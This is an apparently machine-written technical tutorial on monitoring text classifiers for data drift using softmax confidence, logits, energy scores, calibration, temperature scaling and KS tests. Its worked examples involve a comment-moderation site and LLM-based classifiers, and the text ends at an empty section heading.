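# Detecting drift in text classifiers from their confidence and logits, and what these signals miss

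## What does a confidence monitor watch, and what is it meant to catch?

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or the departments that might handle a complaint. Developers train it on texts that people have labelled, check its accuracy on more labelled texts, and then use it on texts that nobody has labelled, so its accuracy is unknown unless someone keeps checking. That accuracy can fall as language and users change, for example from 95% in spring to 85% in autumn. A confidence monitor is meant to detect such a decline from the scores that the classifier attaches to its own decisions, without waiting for correct labels.

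Suppose a website uses a classifier to sort readers' comments into toxic and non-toxic, and hides the toxic ones. Human moderators review only a small sample, and their verdicts come back three weeks later. Until then, the site has little to go on besides the comments and the classifier's scores. *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (Ackerman, Raz and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that needs only the classifier's predicted label and confidence, because correct labels are often late or missing in production.

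### From a comment to a decision

A neural classifier first turns the words of a comment into a long list of numbers. Its last layer condenses that list into one raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose a comment gets a logit of 3.2 for non-toxic and 1.0 for toxic. The exponentials are about 24.5 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 90% and 10%. The classifier picks the label with the larger probability, and the comment stays up. The larger probability, 90%, is the softmax confidence, also called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Logits of 13.2 and 11.0 would give the same 90%, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Some monitors therefore use the logits directly, or the energy score,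 which also reflects the logits' overall level.

A confidence of 90% does not necessarily mean a 90% chance of being right. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential in the softmax function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. They still argued for using confidence because it tends to be higher on correct predictions than on wrong ones, even when its absolute value is misleading.

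A monitor makes the same kind of comparison. It stores the scores from a period of normal operation, called the reference window, and compares each new batch with them. It raises an alarm if the two distributions differ by more than chance would explain. A rise in confidence can matter as much as a fall. When Ackerman and colleagues added images of an unfamiliar class to a stream, they noted that confidence could move either way.

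### Kinds of shift

Shift is any difference between the data used to train or validate a model and the data it now receives. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it as a change in the joint distribution $P(x, y)$, where $x$ is the input (here a comment) and $y$ is its correct label. Drift is shift that arises over time in deployment, as when the site's readers pick up new slang.

The joint distribution of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ can be factored as $P(x)P(y \mid x)$ or $P(y)P(x \mid y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

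- Covariate shift changes $P(x)$ and leaves $P(y \mid x)$ alone. An election brings a flood of political comments, which the moderators judge by the same standards as before.
- Label shift changes $P(y)$ and leaves $P(x \mid y)$ alone. A harassment campaign raises the share of toxic comments from 5% to 20%, though each toxic comment looks like the toxic comments of last year.
- Concept drift changes $P(y \mid x)$, the correct label for the same input. The site rewrites its rules, and a mild insult that used to be acceptable now counts as toxic.

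Work on text often uses a different division. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) splits the features of a text into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which do not. In reviews, "best" and "beautifully" are semantic features because they signal praise for both films and books, while "movie" and "book" are background features. Background shift is a change of domain, topic or style that leaves the set of labels unchanged. For example, the site might open a video-game section, where comments are shorter and rougher but are still either toxic or non-toxic. Most background shift is also covariate shift. Semantic shift occurs when texts arrive that belong to none of the known classes, such as when scammers start posting fake investment offers and moderators file them under a new heading, fraud, that the classifier has no class for.

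None of these names is settled. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) lists prior probability shift, target shift and global drift as other names for label shift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a survey, uses "concept drift" for changes in the inputs, the class proportions or the labels of given inputs. Ackerman and colleagues use "drift" only for changes that hurt performance, and they exclude a change in class proportions, which they say would not normally affect accuracy.

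Label shift should not be excluded, because it can lower overall accuracy even when accuracy within each class stays the same. Suppose the classifier catches 70% of toxic comments and clears 98% of harmless ones. If the share of toxic comments rises from 5% to 20% but the comments within each class look as they did before, both rates stay the same. Overall accuracy still falls from 96.6% to 92.4%, because the classifier makes more errors on toxic comments and the site now receives more of them.

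Less obviously, label shift can also make a classifier's confidence wrong. A crude classifier might check only whether a comment contains the word "clown", which appears in 10% of toxic comments and 1% of harmless ones. While 5% of all comments are toxic, about 34% of the comments with "clown" are toxic, so the classifier predicts "non-toxic" with 66% confidence. The harassment campaign then raises the toxic share to 20%. Now 71% of the comments with "clown" are toxic, but the classifier still predicts "non-toxic" with 66% confidence, even though the rules and the meaning of the word haven't changed. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a similar example, in which a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia in a normal month and stronger evidence during an epidemic.

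The campaign nearly doubles the share of comments that contain "clown", from 1.45% to 2.8%. A circus coming to town could cause the same increase, but the word would keep its old meaning and the old labels would still apply. The classifier cannot distinguish the two streams. Its average confidence is 94.6% in both, but its accuracy is 94.6% with the circus and 80% with the campaign. This classifier is oversimplified, since it never flags anything, but the problem is general. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* states that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Inferring accuracy from a monitor's scores on unlabelled comments therefore requires an assumption about what kind of shift is under way.

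### Calibration

One such assumption is that confidence still matches accuracy, a property called calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier perfectly calibrated if a fraction $p$ of all predictions it makes with confidence $p$ are correct. Out of 100 comments that it classifies with 80% confidence, it should get 80 right.

Nobody can check this for every value of $p$, so the usual method groups predictions into bins by confidence and compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The invented numbers below are for 1,000 comments with known labels, grouped into ten bins of equal width. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) points out that with two classes the bins below 50% stay empty, because the winning class always has at least half the probability.

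| Confidence bin | Comments | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 50 | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| 60–70% | 50 | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| 70–80% | 100 | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| 80–90% | 200 | 86% | 80% | 6 points |
| 90–100% | 600 | 97% | 94% | 3 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of comments in each bin:

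$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ the total number of predictions. The ECE for the table is 0.040, or 4 points. Across all 1,000 comments, average confidence is 88.9% and accuracy is 85.4%. The difference is only 3.5 points because accuracy exceeds confidence in the lowest bin, which partly cancels the gaps in the others. Putting all the comments into a single bin would therefore give an ECE of 0.035 for the same predictions. This dependence on the number of bins, which *Exploring the Potential of Bilevel Optimization for Calibrating Neural Networks* (2025) warns of, makes small differences in ECE between two studies hard to interpret.

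Calibration and accuracy are different properties. The "clown" classifier was perfectly calibrated before the campaign, but it never caught a toxic comment. A model that is well calibrated on one set of data may also be poorly calibrated on another. Guo and colleagues assume that the data used to adjust a model's confidence and the data used to test it come from the same distribution, and shift breaks that assumption. After the campaign, predictions made with 66% confidence were right 29% of the time, but the site could not have discovered this because it had no way to fill in the accuracy column.

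Guo and colleagues also found that the neural networks of 2017 were markedly overconfident. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated.

### Three questions, one score

Using a classifier's own output in this way largely goes back to a paper by Hendrycks and Gimpel (posted in October 2016 and published at ICLR in 2017). They scored single inputs in vision, language and speech. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection". In 2018 Lipton and colleagues applied the idea to whole batches. They proved that under label shift, if the classifier separates the classes at least somewhat, the class proportions have changed if and only if the distribution of its predictions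 has changed. Epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966. Later in 2018, *Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, compared several ways of compressing images before testing a batch for shift. The softmax outputs of an existing classifier worked surprisingly well, even for shifts that were not label shift.

So the same score came to serve different purposes. The site's operators might use it to check whether a particular comment is unlike the training data, whether the stream of comments has changed, or whether accuracy has fallen. Any one of these can happen without the others. During the harassment campaign, the stream changes a great deal although no single comment is unusual. If one comment in a thousand has always been keyboard mashing, the site receives unusual inputs every day from a stream that has not changed. Rabanser and colleagues say that their method cannot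 decide whether a given sample is out of distribution.

A text unlike the training data can also be easy to classify. A comment in mock-Elizabethan verse that calls another reader a poisonous toad may resemble nothing in the training data, but the insult is still plain. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* gives a measured example. A model trained on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, correctly classified 93.8% of held-out film reviews as positive or negative, and 94.4% of Yelp reviews of businesses. Yet the two collections differ so much in wording that a simple word-count model, given examples of both, told them apart almost perfectly. An operator who discarded the Yelp reviews because they looked different would have lost predictions at least as accurate as those on the film reviews.

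Classifiers often misjudge ordinary texts. They can easily miss the sarcasm in an everyday comment such as "Great work as always, genius". Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a sentiment classifier on IMDB film reviews and tested it on more reviews from the same source, so the test was designed to have no shift. The classifier misjudged 11.9% of the test reviews, and its average confidence on those mistakes was 74%.

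Averly and Chao redefine the task in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* because of cases like these. They argue that a detector should reject any input the deployed model would misclassify, whether foreign or familiar, and accept the rest. Whether to reject an input then depends on the model, since a robust classifier can correctly classify texts that a weak one cannot. This seems the more useful target for the comment site, though it means giving up on identifying foreign comments as such.

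Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, still want to detect whether an input comes from a different source than the training data, but conclude that logits are the wrong signal for it. A classifier's logits reflect how unsure it is between the labels it knows, not where the input came from. Most of their evidence is from images, but they include a language model trained on MNLI, a set of sentence pairs that a classifier must label as entailment, contradiction or neutral. At a threshold that accepted 95% of MNLI pairs, the detector also accepted over 95% of pairs from another set, SNLI, which makes it useless for telling the two apart. But SNLI uses the same three labels, and in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* a different model trained on MNLI still labeled 80.4% of SNLI pairs correctly, compared with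 84.8% on MNLI. Someone who cares only about accuracy would not want an alarm on most SNLI pairs, but would want to know about the 4.4-point drop.

The same ambiguity affects alarms about whole streams. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish benign shifts, which hardly affect performance, from malignant ones, which damage it, and say that shifts are constant in practice and often benign. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*, expect a confidence monitor not to raise an alarm when the data change but performance does not, which would spare the site many false alarms. They can expect this only in typical cases. The circus and the campaign produced the same scores, so a monitor would have to raise an alarm for both or for neither. Yet the "clown" classifier's accuracy, which was 95% before either, fell by less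 than half a percentage point with the circus and by 15 points with the campaign.

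## Which scores can be read from a classifier's outputs?

A classifier with $K$ classes produces $K$ logits for every text, and most monitors reduce them to a single number. Common choices are softmax confidence, the margin between the top two classes, entropy, the maximum logit and the energy score. The first three can be computed from the probabilities alone, while the last two require the logits.

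A shop might use a classifier to send complaints to billing, delivery or returns. Suppose it gives one complaint the logits (4, 1, 0) and another (8, 5, 4).

| Score | Formula | (4, 1, 0) | (8, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | $\max_k p_k$ | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Margin | $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$ | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| Entropy | $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Maximum logit | $\max_k z_k$ | 4 | 8 |
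| Energy score, sign reversed | $\log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$ | 4.07 | 8.07 |

Here $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest probabilities, and the logarithms are natural. The second complaint's logits are each 4 higher than the first's, which changes only the last two rows.

### Scores from the probabilities

Softmax confidence does not depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. The margin also uses the score of the second-ranked class, and entropy uses the whole distribution. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely.

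With three or more classes, these scores can disagree. Suppose a complaint about a refund for a lost parcel gets probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and a vague complaint gets 50%, 25% and 25%. Both predictions have the same confidence, but the first is less certain by margin (0.01 against 0.25) because two departments are nearly tied, while the second is less certain by entropy (1.04 against 0.74) because all three departments remain plausible.

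With two classes, the larger probability, the margin and the entropy all rank texts in the same order of certainty. If the larger probability is $p$, the margin is $2p - 1$ and the entropy is $-p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$. As $p$ goes from 0.5 to 1, the margin rises and the entropy falls. *Frugal Algorithm Selection* (2024) notes that the rankings match when the scores are used to choose which examples to label. If the comment site sent its least certain 5% of comments to moderators, it would send the same comments whichever score it used.

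Average entropy can still differ between batches with the same average confidence and margin. For example, it is 0.50 for a batch with 80% confidence throughout, but 0.34 for a batch split evenly between 60% and 100%. A monitor that compares whole distributions of confidence would already detect that difference, so it doesn't need entropy as well.

The number of classes also affects what a value means. The lowest possible confidence is 50% with two classes, 33% with three and 1.3% with 77. A shop that adds a fourth department therefore needs a new reference window.

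### Scores from the logits

The maximum logit is the highest raw class score, taken before the softmax. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* for image classifiers with hundreds of classes, many of which look alike. A familiar image can get low confidence from such a classifier because the probability is split among several similar classes. Similarly, a complaint with the logits (9, 9, 1) gets a confidence of only 50%, but its maximum logit is high.

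AUROC measures detection as the chance that a random foreign input looks more foreign by its score than a random familiar one, so 50% is guessing. On Places365, a large collection of scenes, the maximum logit raised average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. The gain was 2 points on ImageNet and 0.14 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten fairly distinct classes. A text classifier with two or three distinct classes may gain just as little. The maximum logit is also useful when a text can have several labels at once, such as "insult" and "threat", because a classifier that scores each label separately has no softmax to take a confidence from.

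Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as $-\log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$ and treat inputs with high energy as foreign. The table above reverses the sign, so higher values mean more familiar. They relate energy to softmax confidence by an identity:

$$\log \max_k p_k = \max_k z_k - \log \sum_k \exp(z_k)$$

For the first complaint, the log of the confidence is the largest logit minus the sign-reversed energy, or 4 − 4.066 = −0.066. Both terms tend to be larger for familiar inputs, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In one published example, a familiar image and an unfamiliar one had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their sign-reversed energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

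They also compared the two scores on six sets of foreign images, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar CIFAR-10 images. Energy accepted 33% of the foreign images on average, and softmax confidence accepted 51%. The gain in AUROC was much smaller, from 90.9% to 91.9%, and energy did worse on two of the six sets. Energy also beat confidence on text in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, where Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) tested a classifier of news headlines on other collections.

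By the same identity, negative energy and the maximum logit are often nearly equal. They differ by $-\log \max_k p_k$, which is about 0.01 at 99% confidence and at most about 0.69 with two classes.

Liu and colleagues also argue that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, so that unusual inputs get high energy. Training does not guarantee this, because the standard loss does not fix the overall level of the logits. The loss is the negative log of the correct class's probability, so if billing is correct, the logits (4, 1, 0) and (8, 5, 4) both give a loss of 0.066. A team therefore has to check on its own classifier whether a high level goes with familiar texts.

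Geometry gives at least one reason to expect some connection. A typical last layer computes each logit by multiplying the text's internal vector by a weight vector for the class. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) point out in *MANO* that if the weight vectors have equal length, a logit's size is proportional to the text's distance from the boundary where that logit is zero. They also warn that the softmax saturates, pushing one probability close to one and the rest close to zero. With two classes, a lead of 10 between the logits gives 99.995% confidence, and a lead of 20 gives 99.9999998%. A log that keeps four decimal places would store both as 1.0000.

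Some scores computed from the logits don't depend on their overall level. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proposes one such score, the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 3.5 for both complaints. The paper reports that familiar and foreign inputs often have similar average logits, but the logits of foreign inputs are closer together.

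### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{\exp(z_k / T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j / T)}$$

With $T = 2$, the logits (4, 1, 0) become (2, 0.5, 0), and confidence falls from 93.6% to 73.6%. Billing still has the highest probability, so accuracy does not change. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence, and a temperature below 1 raises it. The logits (8, 5, 4) also give 73.6% at $T = 2$, so temperature scaling does not recover the overall level of the logits, which the softmax removed.

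Developers usually choose $T$ to minimise the loss on labelled texts kept out of training. In 2017 Guo and colleagues used $T$ to reduce expected calibration error from 8.0% to 4.1% on 20 Newsgroups, a set of online posts, and from 6.6% to 1.8% on film reviews sorted into two classes. On Reuters news, the error was already below 1% and rose slightly.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a single best temperature exists as long as the classifier gets at least one of these texts wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, where the classifier would be 100% confident in every prediction. This could easily happen to a team that calibrates on 50 easy comments. They mention forbidding temperatures below 1 as one remedy. They also show that scaling log-probabilities gives the same result as scaling logits, so the method works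 on a classifier that returns only probabilities.

With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which of two texts has the higher confidence. With more classes it can, as *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) shows with a small example. Input A has class probabilities of 45%, 40%, 10% and 5%, and input B has 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. At a temperature of 0.3, A's confidence rises to 59% but B's rises to 77%, because A's second class keeps much of the probability while B's other three classes lose most of theirs. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls such reordering very rare because two inputs are exactly tied only at isolated temperatures. But a pair that swaps order at one tie stays swapped until the next, so isolated ties don't show that few pairs change order.

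A change of temperature between the reference window and the current batch is the larger danger for a monitor. If the shop refits $T$ in June and compares June's confidence with May's, it may get an alarm even though the complaints have not changed. It should recompute May's scores with the new temperature before comparing the two months.

### The predicted class

None of the five scores shows which class the classifier predicted. The logits (4, 1, 0) and (0, 4, 1) give identical values for all of them, though one complaint goes to billing and the other to delivery. Suppose the website's classifier gives toxic and non-toxic comments the same pairs of logits equally often, but with the two values swapped. If the share of comments it labels toxic jumps from 5% to 50% and nothing else changes, the distribution of every score will stay the same, even though the site is now hiding half its comments.

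The site can close this gap by storing the predicted label next to the score and counting the labels. Lipton and colleagues' result on label shift, described earlier, gives a reason to do this. In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested the approach with language models that choose from a numbered list of options. They changed the mix of classes in a set of news articles and used a $\chi^2$ test to compare the predicted labels in windows of 50 items with the usual proportions. The test detected 95–99% of the changes in class mix that monitors of confidence and of the models' internal vectors missed.

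### Large language models as classifiers

A large language model (LLM) does not have one logit per department. It has one for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To use it as a classifier, a developer writes a prompt that contains the text and the possible labels, and reads off how probable each label is as the next token. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual next step, which is to keep only the set $T$ of label tokens and rescale their probabilities $p_i$ to add up to one:

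$$P_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}$$

Suppose the website's model gives "toxic" a probability of 30% and "harmless" 10%, and the other 60% goes to tokens such as "This" or "I" that would start a longer reply. After rescaling, the probability of "toxic" is 75%. If the original probabilities were 72%, 24% and 4%, it would also be 75%. Rescaling therefore discards the total probability of the label tokens, which is 40% in the first case and 96% in the second.

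That total is a poor substitute for confidence, though a sudden fall might still alert the site to a broken prompt. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that raw label probabilities mostly reflected whether the model had understood the task, rather than general uncertainty as hypothesised. Rescaling them improved calibration considerably. Saeed and colleagues recorded the total as a separate signal for spotting wrong answers, but their smaller model's errors were slightly easier to rank without it.

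Labels longer than one token take more work to score. The probability of "very positive" is the probability of "very" times the probability of "positive" after "very". *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this product disadvantages longer labels, and corrects for length before calibrating. Some labels also share a first token, such as "card_arrived" and "card_declined" in a bank's list of customer requests. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) arranges the labels in a tree of tokens and computes the probability of each branch. Saeed and colleagues instead number the options, start the model's reply with "Best answer: [" and score each number together with its closing bracket, so that 1 and 12 remain distinct.

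The energy score does not work when it is computed from these log-probabilities instead of logits. Over the whole vocabulary, the score is always zero because the probabilities sum to one. Over the label tokens alone, it measures only their total probability. Saeed and colleagues tested whether energy could rank wrong answers as riskier than right ones, and got AUROCs of 0.25 and 0.20 on two models. Guessing gives 0.5, so energy tended to rank the right answers as riskier. Softmax confidence reached about 0.75 and 0.80, and a learned score that also used entropy, margin and the number of options did about equally well.

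The learned score did help when one threshold had to serve several tasks. Saeed and colleagues set thresholds meant to keep errors among the accepted answers below 10%. On the smaller model, the confidence threshold missed this target in 15 of 27 tests under shift, while the learned score's threshold missed it in 5. They suggest that a confidence threshold transfers badly between tasks with very different numbers of options. This fits the point above that the lowest possible confidence depends on the number of options.

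### Instruction tuning and reasoning

Most LLMs in use have been trained further to follow instructions, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred answers. Mattei and Loureiro, citing work from 2025, write that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training on text, but that reinforcement learning and reasoning before the answer may both worsen calibration.

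Saeed and colleagues show that label-token probabilities can be far from a model's actual accuracy. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, was right 91.1% of the time on familiar tasks, with an expected calibration error of 0.084. When it sorted financial news from Twitter into 20 topics, it was right 60.2% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.375. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence on the Twitter news was about 98%. Fine-tuning and temperature scaling reduced the average calibration error across nine shifted test sets from 0.182 to 0.078. On the Twitter news, the error was still 0.167 and accuracy had not improved.

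Answer probabilities are harder to interpret in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Once the chain ends with "so this comment is toxic", the label "toxic" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) finds that the probabilities of the final answer can be heavily saturated in these models. Its experiments on two sets of questions therefore used the probabilities from an earlier point. After 95% of the reasoning, a request was added for the model's current answer as a single token, and temperature scaling was applied to the resulting probabilities.

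*CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before reasoning, which concerns whether it can solve the question, from its confidence after reasoning, which concerns whether the answer it reached is correct. A monitor that used one for its reference window and the other for new texts would report a shift not caused by any change in the texts.

Studies report mixed results on whether reasoning improves calibration. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) finds that reasoning models are generally overconfident, and grow more overconfident as they reason more deeply, especially where deeper reasoning does not improve accuracy. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) asked models to state their confidence and found reasoning models better calibrated than comparable models without reasoning. The non-reasoning Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its answers in the 85% or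 95% confidence bin, while a reasoning counterpart used a wider range. Both findings can hold because a reasoning model can be overconfident and still be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart. The second paper measured stated confidence, so it gives little reason to trust the label-token probabilities that follow a chain of thought.

### When the API hides the probabilities

Many teams use an LLM through a provider's programming interface (API), which determines which scores they can read. Some APIs return probabilities for some of the possible tokens, so *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) is too sweeping when it states that token probabilities are not directly accessible in deployment. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies texts by the moral values they express, took log-probabilities from GPT models and looked for the rival label among the 20 most likely tokens. If the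 rival was missing, it gave the chosen label a probability of 1.0.

The rescaled confidence of 1.0 can be too high. Suppose the chosen label has a probability of 30% and the twentieth token has 1%. The rival label missing from the list could have up to 1%, so the rescaled confidence could be as low as 30/31, or 96.8%. A team could store this lower limit instead of 1.0. With 77 possible labels, a list of 20 tokens cannot contain them all, so the team cannot compute the exact entropy. It also cannot compute the energy score, which is never available from log-probabilities.

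If an API returns no log-probabilities, the team can still test for changes in the counts of predicted labels. It can also prompt the model for a confidence score. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities, but models frequently rounded it to multiples of 5%. Rounded scores cluster at a few values, so a small decline in confidence may not change the score of any text.

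The team can also run the model several times on the same text and count how often it returns each label. A reasoning model produces a new chain of thought each time, so the count can reveal disagreement between chains that isn't visible in the saturated probability of the final token. But the count is a coarse measure. If the model would choose "toxic" 98% of the time, there is an 82% probability that ten independent runs all return "toxic". If it would choose "toxic" 99.9% of the time, that probability is 99%. Ten runs per comment would therefore rarely distinguish the two cases, and would take ten times as much compute as a single run.

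## How do the scores of a text stream become an alarm?

To compare a fixed reference window of scores with a window of new ones, a monitor needs a measure of the difference between them and a threshold for raising an alarm. The threshold is harder to choose, because scores vary even without drift, and a monitor that checks them every day has many chances to raise a false alarm.

### The reference window

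The reference scores should come from comments that the classifier did not see in training. A classifier is usually more confident on its training texts than on new ones, so reference scores from training texts could cause an alarm on the first day. Rabanser and colleagues compared their test images with a validation set kept out of training.

The site must also decide whether the reference should move with the stream. Suppose average confidence falls by half a point each week. After half a year, it is 13 points below a fixed reference but only half a point below the previous week, so a monitor with a rolling reference may never raise an alarm. With a fixed reference, however, harmless changes in topics and slang also add up until they cause an alarm. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, used a fixed reference in experiments but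 recommends a rolling one for long deployments in which harmless traffic drifts. The site could keep both, since a few thousand old scores take up almost no space.

### Comparing two windows

The simplest method is to compare averages. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for toxic comments that tracks changes in average entropy, average toxic probability and the share of comments labelled toxic, all of which need only the classifier's outputs. Of four further signals, one uses the wording of the comments, two use human annotations of attacks on identity groups, and one uses the number of toxic comments the classifier missed, which required correct labels in the experiments. The monitor raises an alarm if any of the seven signals passes its own threshold.

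Averages can hide a change. If half the comments move from 90% confidence to 80% and the other half from 90% to 100%, the average stays at 90%. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic detects such a change because it compares whole distributions. For any score $x$, let $F_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the share of reference scores at or below $x$, and $F_{\text{new}}(x)$ the same share for the new window. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

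$$D = \sup_x \,\bigl|F_{\text{new}}(x) - F_{\text{ref}}(x)\bigr|$$

In the example above, no reference score is at or below 85%, but half the new scores are, so $D$ is 0.5. The invented numbers below are closer to what the site might see.

| Confidence at or below | Reference week | New week | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 8% | 3 points |
| 70% | 10% | 17% | 7 points |
| 80% | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
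| 90% | 40% | 48% | 8 points |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

If no score between these levels gives a larger gap, $D$ is 0.10. Whether that is enough for an alarm depends on the number of scores. With $n$ reference scores and $m$ new ones, a KS test at the 5% level reports a difference when

$$D > 1.358\sqrt{\frac{n+m}{nm}}$$

The gap between two large samples from the same distribution exceeds this threshold about 5% of the time. With 500 scores in each sample, the threshold is 0.086, so the table's gap of 0.10 would raise an alarm. With 100 scores in each sample, the threshold rises to 0.192, and the same gap would not raise one.

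With 10,000 scores on each side, the threshold is only about 0.019, so trivial changes can exceed it. For example, 2% of the comments moving from 81% confidence to 79% would be enough. That lowers average confidence by 0.04 percentage points, which for a calibrated classifier means four more errors in 10,000 comments. The distribution has changed, but hardly anyone would need an alarm about it. A site with that much traffic can also require a minimum gap, such as 0.05, before it raises an alarm.

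Small windows, by contrast, can miss real changes. If 5% of the comments come from a new source and the rest are unchanged, no cumulative share can move by more than 0.05, apart from chance. With 500 scores on each side, the threshold is 0.086, so the test will usually miss the new source, however unusual its scores are. A larger reference helps a little. With 10,000 reference scores and 500 new ones, the threshold falls to 0.062, but it can't fall below 0.061 however large the reference is.

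The formula also assumes that few scores are tied, but ties are common when a language model outputs its confidence in multiples of 5%. The test then raises fewer alarms than its 5% level implies. A permutation test avoids this problem by pooling the scores from both windows, shuffling them into two groups of the original sizes a few thousand times, and counting how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the original windows.

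### One test per class

Black-box shift detection applies such tests to the outputs of an existing classifier without looking inside it. Lipton and colleagues introduced it for predicted labels under label shift. Rabanser and colleagues extended it to the full softmax output, with one KS test for each class. The shop from the previous section would compare this week's billing probabilities with the reference ones, then do the same for delivery and returns.

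Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. The Bonferroni correction compensates by running each of the $K$ tests at level $\alpha/K$, where $\alpha$ is the overall significance level. For ten classes and an overall level of 5%, each test runs at 0.5%, which raises the KS threshold from 0.086 to 0.109 with 500 scores in each sample. The correction works however the tests depend on one another, which matters here because the class probabilities add up to one.

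With two classes, the site can run a single test without correction, because the non-toxic probability is one minus the toxic probability and both give the same $D$. It should test the toxic probability rather than softmax confidence, which does not show which class the classifier predicted.

Rabanser and colleagues tested this method on two sets of small images, MNIST's handwritten digits and CIFAR-10's photographs. They simulated ten kinds of shift, including noise, rotation, adversarial changes and the removal of images from one class. Most of these affected 10%, 50% or all of the images. They drew between 10 and 10,000 test images, repeated each test on five random splits, and compared several ways of condensing the images before testing. The table gives the share of shifts detected at the 5% level with each of four condensing methods.

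| What the test compares | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, one KS test per class | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Predicted labels, $\chi^2$ test | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Raw pixels, one KS test per value | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Output of an untrained neural network, one KS test per value | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |

Of these four, the softmax outputs did best at every sample size. Their lead over the next best was 14 points with 1,000 images but only 2 points with 10,000. They also beat the predicted labels, presumably because a probability can change a lot without changing the label. But this method missed many small shifts. With 100 images, it detected 82% of large shifts but only 14% of small ones, and with 10,000 images it still detected only 54% of small ones. When a shift affected only 10% of the images, the method detected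 it in 44% of cases with 500 images and 66% with 10,000.

The tests also detected an unplanned difference between MNIST's standard training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as a random split. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A KS test on the sixes gave a p-value of $2.7 \times 10^{-10}$, which means that chance alone would almost never produce such a difference. The difference did not harm the classifier, so this was again a real shift that did not warrant an alarm.

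These results come from images. Rabanser and colleagues left text to future work, along with data that arrive over time, where neighbouring items tend to be alike. Their figures are for running a test once on one batch, but a comment site needs a monitor it can run every day.

### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

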